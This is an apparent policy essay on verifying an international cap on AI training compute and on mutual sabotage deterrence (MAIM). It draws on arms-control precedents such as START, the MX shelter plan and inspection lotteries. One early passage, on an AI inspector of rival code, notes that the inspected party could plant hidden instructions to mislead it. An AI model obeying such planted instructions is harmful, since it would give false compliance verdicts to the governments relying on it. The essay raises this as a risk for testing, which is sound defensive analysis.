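Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that an AI system might examine a rival's code and report only whether it complies. The two parties would first agree on the questions and test the AI. They would then run it on computers that both had checked and that had no outside connection. The inspected party would load its code, logs or training data, and the AI would read them and give a single answer. Afterward the parties would wipe or destroy the computers' memory.

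From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a simpler approach for nuclear inspections. Their instruments would measure plutonium inside a closed container and show only a red or green light, so that inspectors could confirm it came from weapons without learning a weapon's design. They developed the approach but never put it into routine use. Fleet Intelligence's daily pass or fail result also withholds the underlying measurements, but it checks a chip's firmware, not the purpose of a training run. Rival states do not appear to be using any AI inspector of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

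A verdict reveals very little if the questions are few and fixed. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 125 bytes, while a large model's weights take up about a terabyte. But a few answers can still reveal a valuable number. An inspector who may ask whether a site has more than 500,000 chips, then more than 250,000, and so on, can find the exact count, up to a million, in 20 questions. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on the questions as carefully as on the machine.

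The inspected party also controls everything the AI inspector reads. That party could hide instructions in the code to mislead the AI, or replace the real files with harmless ones. Linked logs and random sampling would make replacing files harder. Researchers would have to test the AI repeatedly against hidden instructions, because one weakness could affect every site it inspected.

A verdict released without its evidence may also be hard to use against a violator. If the AI reports a breach and the accused government says the AI made a mistake, other countries can examine only the AI itself, whereas arms-control inspectors can usually show a photograph, a sample or a serial number. A treaty might let a small panel open the underlying files after an adverse verdict, but a government with secrets to protect would then have a reason to dispute both the verdict's accuracy and the panel's loyalty.

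### Rival inspectors or an international body

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and checked what left its gate, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Chemical and nuclear inspectors instead work for international organizations and report to all the members.

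Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compare the two models in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They use a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research center at Uppsala University in Sweden, that covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95% of mechanisms, and institutions supplied the inspectors in 4.9%. In treaties among many countries, institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of mechanisms.

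Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that send back data, eight to nine times as often as rival inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this as support for making continuous monitoring the main check on AI, with site visits when something looks wrong.

The comparison is useful but rests on few cases. If it includes all 99 mechanisms, the percentages fit three institutional mechanisms out of 61 in two-country treaties and 18 out of 38 in the others, or 21 in all. Reclassifying a handful could change the ratio considerably. The work also came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and it shows an association without establishing a cause. International bodies often watch material that stays in one place for years, which suits cameras. They also have far more sites than inspectors. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities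 a year at more than 1,300 facilities, an average of little more than two per facility. If visits to data centers were that rare, a party could easily finish a forbidden run between them. An AI inspectorate would therefore need remote monitoring regardless of who employed its inspectors.

Rival inspectors have an advantage the percentages don't capture, because each government trusts its own people and can compare what they find with secret intelligence it would never give an international body. The treaties reflect this. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with national technical means (a state's own tools for observing others, such as satellites) and all seven bans on concealment appear in two-country treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union could each rely on their own satellites and raise doubts in a private commission, without having to convince anyone else.

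That would suit a cap between the United States and China, at least at first. It would work less well for other countries, which would have to take one rival's word against the other's. A cap would also be hard to limit to two countries, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and companies are building large data centers in the Gulf. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral organization's findings are harder to dismiss as political, and that hundreds of countries could hardly coordinate inspections of one another.

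An international body would have trouble hiring senior AI engineers, who may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year on leading projects, while nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000. It might also hesitate to confront a powerful member. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request challenge inspections of a violator that a great power protects, so they propose that unusual readings automatically trigger an inspection. This would spare a small country from accusing a large one. But the parties would have to agree beforehand on which readings count as unusual, and an owner who knew the threshold could try to stay just below it.

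## Does confirming a cap give the other side a target list?

Inspectors who account for nearly all of a country's AI chips will usually learn where the chips are. If relations later broke down, a rival with the same records could use them to target the chips. This is an example of the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that shows compliance can also help an adversary attack. How serious the problem is for a compute cap depends on whether inspectors need to know where the chips are or only how many there are, and on how much the rival already knows.

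### Coe and Vaynman's model

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this trade-off as the main obstacle to arms control in general. They consider the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can always let the other side inspect it. Even filling a country with inspectors would cost little compared with a war, so states that still refuse must have something to lose by being inspected.

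Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. In each round the monitoring state offers a settlement of whatever they are disputing. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to try to arm in secret. If the attempt comes to light, the deal ends, and the monitoring state may respond with an arms race or a war. In slightly simplified form, the main variables are:

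| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | The chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in one round |
| k | The cost of the attempt |
| G | What the arming state gains if it succeeds |
| S | The most that the deal can offer the arming state for complying |
| τ | The chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded |
| W | What the monitoring state could expect from a war or an arms race, given what it has learned |

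Leaving aside a discount for later rounds, the arming state will comply if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the chance that cheating becomes known, multiplied by what the cheater then loses. Cheating becomes known if it succeeds, because the cheater will want to bargain with its new weapon, or if it fails and the monitor detects it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost.

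Suppose G is 100, S is 20 and k is 2. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success in each round, the monitor needs at least a 33% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, the monitor needs at least an 88% chance of detecting it. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore requires much closer monitoring.

Closer monitoring also tends to raise W, because inspectors may notice weak defenses, recruit spies or learn where to strike. At some point the monitoring state would do better by exploiting what it knows than by keeping the deal. Suppose that happens once monitoring detects 60% of attempts. The two states can then agree to limit the slower weapon, with monitoring that detects anywhere between 33% and 60% of attempts. They cannot agree to limit the faster one, because monitoring close enough to reassure one side would leave the other too exposed.

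Without the trade-off, a deal is always possible in the model, however quickly the arming state could cheat. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would see the cheating at once and respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. Neither side would be worse off militarily, and both would save the cost of an arms race while the deal lasted. A short breakout time therefore does not by itself rule out a compute cap. But this argument assumes that a government stays as ready to respond after signing as it was before, and critics of weak verification have long warned that treaties make governments complacent. The model also assumes that monitors never raise false alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, and compute accounting could produce many.

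The severity of the trade-off depends on what a treaty limits and what other secrets are kept in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear explosive material with a ban on turning it into weapons. The production ban requires inspections at a few large plants that work slowly, while the weapons ban would require access to many military bases, because a small team could do the work quickly at any of them.

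AI has features of both cases. A large training run needs a big installation, but the chips are small and look the same whether or not they are being used to break a limit. Most large clusters in the United States belong to companies, so inspectors would find fewer military secrets there than on a base, but they would still be close to model weights and code that a rival would want.

### Evidence from three periods

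Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein and inspections of his palaces and security service could have helped that effort.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would report it and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Air forces were harder to limit because a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors had managed to check for this in defeated Germany, and France wanted inspections in any wider agreement. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how poorly stocked its forces were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard." France might then have stopped believing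 Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

The first Cold War agreement to limit long-range missiles came in 1972, after a similar proposal failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could count missile silos without anyone's permission. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they traveled on trucks. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized they did not want Soviet inspectors in American factories on those terms. They later settled on continuous inspection of one production site, using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership concluded that its generals were mainly protecting themselves from embarrassment.

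These cases are good evidence that negotiators worried about the trade-off, but weaker evidence that its severity decided the outcome. Both superpowers began to see inspections as less dangerous when their leaders wanted a treaty more, so their wish for a deal may have changed their estimate of the danger. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but they may not be typical of smaller disputes.

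Negotiators can also keep inspectors away from the most sensitive sites. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let inspectors closely monitor reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman point out that easy access to those bases could have given the United States targeting information for a future war.

### 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters

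American planners once designed a missile system that the Soviet Union was supposed to be able to count but not locate. By the late 1970s, they expected Soviet missiles to become accurate enough to destroy most American missiles in their silos. President Jimmy Carter's administration therefore planned to keep moving a new missile, the MX. The Air Force would have shuffled 200 of them at random among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah (Sevin, 2019, *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*). The shelters would have been about a mile apart, so that one warhead could not destroy two.

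That is 23 shelters for each missile. An attacker who didn't know which shelters were occupied would need at least 4,600 warheads to hit all 200 missiles, which would have carried about 2,000 warheads. According to the Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980), the Soviet Union was meant to see that an attack would use up more warheads than it destroyed. Planners called the secrecy this required "preservation of location uncertainty." *Acronyms and Glossary*, an appendix to a 1981 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, defines it as engineering the missile, its vehicle and the shelters so that an outsider could not tell which shelters held missiles.

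The Soviet Union still had to be able to check that there were only 200 missiles. The main check would have been at the entrance to the shelter area. *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing* (Soule and Davison, 1979), a Congressional Budget Office paper, describes an early version of this check. Workers would assemble each missile at a special site that satellites could watch, then send it to the shelters by rail, slowly enough for satellites to record the journey. The Air Force would build its decoys and transport vehicles inside the shelter area, so that nobody could mistake them for missiles at the entrance. The area would have no building where a crew could assemble a missile out of sight.

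The planners later replaced the railroad with a road and added more checks. *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits government programs for Congress, describes these checks. Barriers would block the road into each group of shelters, and moving one would leave a mark visible to satellites. Each shelter's roof would also have two covered openings. At least once a year, workers would dig away five feet of earth and remove the covers so that satellites could photograph the inside. After they put the covers back, the Air Force could move the missile again, and the Soviet photographs would soon be out of date.

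The Air Force estimated that these additional checks would cost about $1 billion. GAO thought the roof openings were probably unnecessary, given the check at the entrance. Sevin recalls doubts about whether the roof openings weakened the shelters. A feature added for counting may therefore have made the missiles a little easier to destroy, even though the plan kept counting separate from locating.

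The plan's larger weakness was that satellites could count only the missiles that came through the entrance. Soule and Davison worried that the Soviet Union might copy the system and secretly store extra missiles and launchers in warehouses. Monitoring the factories would be the best protection, but they doubted that Moscow would allow it. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of the same 1981 study, adds that a country with thousands of empty shelters would already have the roads and crews to deploy extra missiles, which would be hard to detect once inside.

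The same chapter describes a weapon for which no compromise worked. Negotiators of SALT II, a treaty signed in 1979, could not find a way to count long-range missiles on surface ships without making the ships too easy to attack. An enemy could follow the ships if they looked distinctive, and would know where to search if they stayed in a limited area. The treaty would therefore have banned ships carrying these missiles.

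President Ronald Reagan canceled the MX shelters in 1981 amid concerns about keeping the locations secret, predicting the Soviet threat and harming the environment, so no one found out whether the scheme would have worked.

### A lottery for empty shelters

While the plan was still alive, analysts looked for ways to inspect the shelters without revealing where the missiles were. Berinati and Henry (1980), in *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes*, assessed three of them for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon. Their example had 4,000 shelters and 200 permitted missiles. The most secretive scheme was a lottery:

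1. A neutral official takes 4,000 numbered balls, one for each shelter, and puts each inside a cover with a different number. Only the missiles' owner records which cover hides which ball.
2. The official mixes the covered balls.
3. The owner removes and destroys the 200 balls that stand for shelters with missiles. It declares the other 3,800 shelters empty.
4. The official draws some of the remaining balls at random and opens their covers, and inspectors visit those shelters.
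5. The official destroys the rest unopened.

If the owner is honest, inspectors visit only empty shelters and never learn where a missile is. If the owner has extra missiles, it can still remove only 200 balls, so the shelters that hold the extra missiles stay in the draw.

For M extra missiles and N inspections, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − C(3,800 − M, N) ÷ C(3,800, N)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b shelters from a. The result is slightly higher than the sampling formula used earlier for misreported chips would give, because no shelter is inspected twice. With 120 extra missiles, 20 inspections would detect the cheating about 47% of the time.

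| Extra missiles | Chance of detection with 20 inspections | With 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 41% |
| 60 | 27% | 80% |
| 120 | 47% | 96% |
| 200 | 66% | 99.6% |

The lottery works well against a large violation, but an owner with 20 extra missiles, a tenth more than the treaty allowed, would escape detection in 100 inspections about 59% of the time. Berinati and Henry thought detection rates for such small violations were likely to be unacceptable. To catch 20 extra missiles 95% of the time, inspectors would have to visit about 530 shelters. Four separate rounds of 100 inspections would find at least one extra missile about 88% of the time, if the extra missiles stayed in the system.

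The lottery would give an attacker very little information. After 100 inspections, the attacker could cross 100 empty shelters off a list of 4,000, but the owner could then move missiles into some of those shelters.

The other two schemes revealed more. In one, the owner declared how many missiles were in each random set of 20 shelters, and inspectors then opened whole sets. Opening 100 shelters would reveal five missiles on average. In the other, inspectors opened one shelter in each of several groups and searched further wherever they found a missile, which would reveal about three. The owner could move the missiles afterward, but some people feared that the inspectors' government would use a missile in a known place to test a secret detector. One of the schemes' designers suggested letting the owner remove the declared number of missiles from a set just before inspectors arrived.

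The lottery required the owner's representative to have a master list of every missile's location, and a spy who stole that list would learn far more than any inspector.

### What the START treaties disclosed

Later treaties required much more disclosure. Under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates of their missile silos. Silos can't move, and satellites had found them years before, so neither side learned much from the exchange.

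Mobile missiles needed special rules. A country had to base its truck-mounted launchers in small restricted areas, each no larger than five square kilometers and with no more than ten launchers. The launchers could leave for exercises or maintenance, or scatter in a crisis. Up to seven times a year, the other side could ask for a display at a particular base. Crews then had to open the garage roofs and display the launchers so that satellites could see them. Inspectors also watched the gate of the factory at Votkinsk, and each mobile missile had a unique identifier.

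START thus used two ideas from the MX plan, counting at the place of assembly and occasionally opening the roof. An enemy would know where the garages were, but not where the launchers went after dispersing. New START, in force from 2011 until February 2026, also had the two sides exchange silo coordinates, and it extended unique identifiers to all the long-range missiles it covered.

### Counting chips without listing the sites

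AI chips have a similar natural entrance, because only a few factories can make them. Inspectors could record the serial number of every chip that leaves a factory and the country that receives it, without following the chip to a building. They could later draw serial numbers at random and ask the country to bring those chips to a neutral inspection room. The chips would be easy to move, since an eight-chip server fits in a truck. As in the earlier sampling example, if 1% of the registered chips had gone missing, 300 draws would probably reveal it, without inspectors ever seeing a data center.

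This could help confirm a limit on chip holdings, but not a limit on training. It would show that a country had kept the chips it was supposed to have. It would miss smuggled chips and any others that had never passed a monitor. The register in the MIRI draft treaty would disclose much more. It gives the location of all but the smallest clusters, so it is close to a complete target list.

The MX lottery would not help much in finding undeclared chips. It depended on both sides knowing where all the shelters were, and on each extra missile needing its own shelter. AI chips can go in any building with enough power and cooling, and a cheater can put thousands in one building. Suppose 10,000 buildings in a country could house a large cluster, and one of them secretly does. A hundred random visits would have a 1% chance of finding it. Inspectors would need tips, power records or satellite images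 to choose better.

A lottery would fit better once inspectors had a list of data centers and wanted to know what the chips were doing. Suppose a country registers 200 data centers but wants to hide which ten do military work. It could remove those ten from the draw, as the MX owner removed its 200 balls, and inspectors could check 20 of the other 190 for forbidden training. If one of the 190 were hosting a year-long forbidden run, a single draw would have about an 11% chance of including it. Twelve monthly draws would have a 74% chance of including it at least once, provided the run did not move.

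The ten exempt data centers would be a serious gap, though, because they could host a prohibited run. A shelter that the MX owner removed from the draw could hold only one missile, which the treaty permitted. To rule out a prohibited run under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, all ten data centers together would need fewer than about 7,900 H100s, the number that could finish such a run in a year. Inspectors would have to confirm that limit somehow, and few armed forces would want to accept it.

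### What repeated inspections would reveal

A plan to inspect randomly chosen data centers would protect locations at first but eventually reveal most of them. MX crews could move their missiles after an inspection, but an owner can't move a data center, so each site that inspectors visit stays on the list. If a country had 200 secret sites and inspectors visited 20 of them at random every quarter, the inspectors would know, on average, 34% of the sites after one year, 57% after two and 88% after five.

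Inspectors would discover the largest sites sooner if they chose chips at random and examined them where they were. A sample of 300 chips would include at least one from a site with 1% of the country's chips about 95% of the time, and from a site with 0.1% about 26% of the time.

Disclosing the locations of the biggest data centers would give the other side little new targeting information because, like missile silos, these sites are fixed, conspicuous and mostly known already. Rival governments could exchange the sites' coordinates, as they did with silos.

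A full register would also reveal small and secret clusters. In the earlier example of a rival with a million chips, it would let the attacker reach the 100,000 it had failed to find. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, W would rise little when a country declared its well-known data centers and much more when it declared the clusters that might have survived an attack. A cap's inspectors would most want to see those same clusters, because a cheater would prefer to use them.

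An inspector at a large site also learns things that a satellite can't show, such as which cooling pumps have no backup and which hall houses the most advanced project. Staying ready to strike requires this kind of knowledge, which is among the hardest to get from outside. A limit on training would expose more of it than a limit on chip holdings, because inspectors would need to know how the chips were used. Negotiators could reduce the exposure by giving inspectors only the readings they need, as earlier negotiators did with the sensor for intermediate-range missiles. Monitoring tools that report whether a site complies, but not the underlying data, are meant to do the same.

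### From hiding targets to exposing them

The MX plan used secrecy to protect the means of retaliation. If Soviet leaders had known which shelters held missiles, they might have hoped to destroy the missiles before the United States could fire them. MAIM, by contrast, works only if each side can find and attack the other's data centers.

A government that accepted MAIM would have less reason to refuse inspections under a cap, because it would already have agreed to leave its data centers open to attack. Inspections would also reveal less where spies and satellites had already found most of the data centers. A government that rejected MAIM would probably see a chip register as help for its enemies, especially if they kept planning attacks.

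Even a government that accepted MAIM could not be sure how its rival would use the list. The rival could destroy a competitor's data centers to take the lead itself, even if that competitor was not seeking dominance. This is the central problem in Coe and Vaynman's model, in which the monitoring state cannot promise to ignore an advantage it gained by monitoring.

The fear of retaliation gives the monitoring state some reason not to attack. A country that lost its data centers would still have its missiles and probably most of its hackers, and under a mutual cap it would also have a list of the attacker's sites. It could retaliate in kind, whereas a country that had lost all its nuclear missiles could not. Two governments might therefore exchange lists of data centers more safely than lists of hidden missiles.

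That protection depends on what each side has to lose. Most of the large sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, so an exchange of attacks on data centers could destroy more American computing power than Chinese. But China might lose a larger share of its computing power because it has less to spare. Each government could reasonably believe that the other would gain more from exchanging lists. They could start by listing the largest sites, which both can already see, and leave the smaller ones until inspections are routine.

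## Would information gathered for strike-readiness help to confirm a cap?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and "mature into a system of international verification." They think governments won't hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage supplies one. Their claim also depends on whether the information gathered for sabotage would be useful to inspectors. A state that has spent years preparing to disable its rival's data centers will know a good deal about them, and inspectors could use some of that knowledge to confirm a compute cap. But the state may have learned very little about how many chips its rival owns or how much computation those chips have done.

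### What carries over

| Information collected for strike-readiness | Use in confirming a cap |
|---|---|
| Site locations | Can expose sites missing from a declaration |
| Power estimates | Can expose large understatements of chip numbers |
| Hardness | Almost none |
| Reports on a project's progress | Can give inspectors leads and help negotiators set thresholds |
| Secret access to the rival's computers | Little, and it may discredit the rival's records |

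Locations are the most useful item, because a state can compare them with what its rival declares. Suppose the rival leaves 10% of its large sites out of its declaration, and the other state's spies have found 30 of its sites. If those 30 are effectively a random selection, the chance that at least one is missing from the declaration is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

This works only if the rival doesn't know which sites the spies have found. If it does, it can declare those 30 and leave out others. Spies are also less likely to find the sites that a cheat has hidden best, so the real chance would be lower. A published target list may frighten the owners, but it is no use for this test because it shows them which sites they can't leave out of a declaration. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published such a list in 2026, naming 29 technology targets in the region that they planned to strike, according to Egypt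 Independent.

Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors at the IAEA have often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through their own work. But when an inspector follows up such a tip by asking about an undeclared building, the owner learns that somebody has found it. That matters little for a huge campus, which can't be moved. The owner of a small cluster could move it, though, so a state that wants to be able to strike the cluster if the cap collapses has a reason to say nothing, even though inspectors need the most help with small clusters.

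Power estimates are a rougher check. Most of Epoch AI's estimates are probably accurate to within a factor of 1.4, so a party that declares 100,000 H100s at one campus could have another 40,000 there without clearly contradicting the estimate. Those 40,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks. An intelligence agency can probably make better estimates, but inspectors would still have to count the chips on site.

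Information about a site's hardness would hardly help to confirm a cap, since the thickness of a roof has nothing to do with the number of chips under it. Only excavation data could help a little. If satellite images showed workers removing far more earth than the declared floor plan required, inspectors would have a reason to look for hidden rooms.

Reports on a project's progress help inspectors when they reveal an undeclared site or a false record. More often, they only show how advanced the project is. Suppose a spy learns that a rival's new model now does most of its developer's research. That might justify sabotage under MAIM, but it wouldn't show a breach of a training cap, because the developer could have trained the model within the limit.

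Spies also depend on weak security. Barnett and Scher point out that mutual threats of sabotage largely require security strong enough to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. A cap doesn't need this balance, because the owner lets inspectors in. If developers tighten their security, a state may lose its spies' reports before it has inspections to replace them.

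### What states would have to build anew

An attacker seldom needs to know exactly how many chips a rival has. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track AI chips, but as a separate part of their strategy, meant to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states. If the United States and China each tracked the chips their own companies made, each would have a good inventory of its own chips but a poor one of its rival's. The two inventories could become the first declarations under a cap, and each side would then have to check the other's.

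The information gathered for strike-readiness includes no real equivalent of usage logs. An attacker wants to know what kind of work a data center does, while an inspector confirming a limit on training has to account for how its chips were used over months. Inspectors may also have to decide whether a cloud company or its customer broke a rule, and whether a government was behind it, a problem Baker and colleagues raise. An attacker who only wants to stop a computation can disable the chips without finding out who rented them.

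Secret access to a rival's computers is a poor substitute for access that both sides trust, and using it to prepare for sabotage can make the rival's own records less convincing as evidence. Suppose the logs at a Chinese data center show a run above the cap. If American hackers have been preparing to corrupt files there, China can say that they forged the entry, and other countries will struggle to rule this out. Codes linking each log entry to the one before would show whether anyone had altered the log later, but not whether the entry was false when the computer recorded it. Inspectors would need monitoring devices that neither government's hackers could reach.

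### Abecassis's circularity objection

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis objected that using threats to get inspections is circular, because a state may need inspections to tell whether its rival has crossed the red line. States can avoid this circularity in several ways, each of which requires observers to know something different.

Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with an ambiguous red line and make it more precise as the two governments talk and learn more about each other's projects. At first the state would need only enough evidence from spies to justify a mild step. Under the earlier decision rule for false alarms and misses, if a mistaken minor disruption counts as a loss of 5 and a miss as a loss of 100, a suspicion of about 5% is enough to justify the disruption, provided it would avert the harm.

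The state can then ask for an inspection and learn something from the answer. How much it learns depends on what an innocent rival would do. Suppose the state thinks there is a 10% chance that a project is dangerous, and that the owner of a dangerous project would refuse inspectors 90% of the time:

| Chance that an innocent owner refuses | Chance that the project is dangerous, after a refusal |
|---|---|
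| 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% |

If inspections would expose valuable secrets, innocent owners will often refuse them too, so a refusal proves little. A refusal reveals much more if inspectors can check compliance without taking secrets away. Researchers are developing methods for doing this, mainly for treaties. These verification tools may have to be developed early for deterrence to mature as Hendrycks and Khoja describe.

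A state could also threaten a rival's harmless AI projects, or assets unrelated to AI, unless the rival admits inspectors, an option Abecassis considers. The red line is then refusing inspectors, which is easy to observe. The state needs to know where the rival's valuable assets are and how much the rival cares about them, but almost nothing about its AI. This option requires the least information and is probably the most dangerous, since it amounts to blackmail. Abecassis also warns that transparency won by coercion would need the utmost scrutiny before anyone could trust it. A government that admitted inspectors under threat might show them a site it had cleaned up beforehand, so the state would still need an independent source of information.

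The most convincing solution is to draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, as Abecassis prefers. Observers can watch construction without anyone's permission. If the line is set at 100 megawatts per data center and estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.4, observers can be fairly confident that a site is over the line when they estimate its power above 140 megawatts, and under it when they estimate less than about 70. They would need to inspect only the sites in between.

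A line drawn at chip production is harder to monitor if it depends on how much a factory produces. A new factory is difficult to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell how many working chips it makes, so they would need its records or good sources inside.

With either early line, the attacker has to learn much of what a cap's inspectors will later want to know, including who makes the chips and where they go. Much more of its information would therefore help to confirm a cap than if it had focused on detecting automated research. The drawback is that an early line also covers harmless data centers, so it would work much like a compute cap that one state imposed on another by threat. Hendrycks and Khoja treat earlier lines as a fallback that transparency would help to enforce. States could begin, though, by using satellites to watch large construction projects.

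### The buildings that suit each arrangement

| Facilities | Effect on strike-readiness | Effect on confirming a cap |
|---|---|---|
| A few large, known sites | Easier | Easier |
| Sites far from cities | An attack harms fewer civilians | Little difference |
| A buried site that inspectors may enter | Physical attack is harder | Little difference |
| Many small, declared sites | Harder | Inspectors must make more visits |
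| Hidden sites | Harder | Much harder |

Both arrangements work best when a country keeps its chips in a few large, known places. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that MAIM will work, partly because developers might hide, bury or spread out their projects. But they also list some measures that could support it, including more specialized AI infrastructure. A defender of MAIM who commented on their essay suggested that states could concentrate their chips and disclose their number, location and use. That disclosure would provide almost everything a cap requires, if the other side could check it.

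Specialized data centers would help with both strike-readiness and confirming a cap, because ordinary cloud data centers do many kinds of work. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a London defense think tank, judges it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military was using the Gulf data centers it struck in March 2026. Cloud companies don't publish where they run each customer's work, and they can move it between sites. If a data center only trained AI models, an attacker could be surer of what it was hitting, and an inspector would have fewer kinds of work to account for.

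Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centers to be far from cities so that an attack would harm fewer people. Distance does little to help an inspector, who has to count the same chips wherever the data center is. A remote campus may be slightly easier to monitor if it has its own power supply and only one road, but those features would help just as much near a city.

The two arrangements conflict over whether data centers may be buried. Under a cap, 20,000 chips in a mine are as acceptable as 20,000 in a warehouse, provided inspectors can enter and the owner has no secret tunnel to another hall. Burial might even make a government more willing to declare the site. Baker and colleagues suggest shielding as one answer to the fear that an adversary could use declarations to choose military targets. But Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to shield data centers, because MAIM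 depends on them staying vulnerable. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney thought a state could threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data center. To carry out that threat, the state would have to distinguish the excavation from one for a mine, a subway or a military bunker.

Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of an early international ban on putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines, to increase confidence that nobody is developing AI in secret. At first, the ban would serve both strike-readiness and a compute cap. The cap would no longer need it once inspectors had reliable access, but a state that still wanted to be able to attack data centers physically if the cap failed would want to keep the ban.

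### What owners do when they fear an attack

Threats can also destroy the information both arrangements need. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, rejects MAIM and recommends that the United States make its AI infrastructure harder to attack, which can include hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI programs, which would be much harder if China followed the same advice about hiding. His plan includes mutual promises not to attack, which might give both countries less reason to hide, though he doubts promises alone would be enough.

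Businesses have reacted to attacks by spreading out. After the Gulf strikes, AWS advised customers to move their work to data centers outside the conflict area, according to RUSI. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reports that investors and analysts expected businesses to store data in more locations. These customers wanted to keep ordinary services running, so their behavior is only weak evidence of what a government would do with its most important AI chips.

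Dispersing and hiding chips affects the confirmation of a cap differently from a strike. Suppose a country moves one million H100s from 20 campuses into 200 buildings with 5,000 each. Each building would draw about 6 megawatts, less than satellites can reliably detect. Suppose also that outsiders find only half the buildings. An attacker who disabled all of those would leave 500,000 chips running, so a project that needed the full million would take twice as long. An inspector with the same information would miss 500,000 chips, about 63 times the 7,900 that could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

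If the country declared all 200 buildings, the inspector would have ten times as many places to visit but could still count every chip. The attacker would still have to hit 200 targets, and Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that either the United States or China could strike hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Dispersal alone therefore mainly undermines strike-readiness, while concealment undermines both arrangements.

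### When preparing to strike shortens the path to a cap

States would gain the most by recording where chips go before the threat of attack gives owners a reason to hide them. Barnett and Scher suggest that a secret data center would become much less likely if the major powers immediately began tracking every AI chip. Without such tracking, years of threats could leave inspectors with more hidden chips to find than if there had been no threats.

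The states would also have to be willing to share what they knew. An intelligence service gives inspectors no leads if it keeps every small site secret as a possible target. And a government will hesitate to declare its own sites if doing so would leave it more exposed to attack. This trade-off is at the center of Coe and Vaynman's model.

Even under good conditions, knowing the locations in advance would save only a modest amount of time. Scher and Thiergart estimated that states could set up a chip register and physical inspections in less than a year, so preparations to verify a limit on holdings could be shortened by only part of a year. Knowing the locations would do almost nothing to speed up verification of a limit on training, because engineers would probably still need years to develop secure ways to monitor what chips compute.

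Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can hold for some years. If governments paid for that engineering in the meantime, they might be ready to verify both kinds of limit by the time they wanted a treaty. If they spent those years only on better espionage and sabotage, they would know where many of the chips were when negotiations began, but would have no trusted way to check what the chips had been used for.
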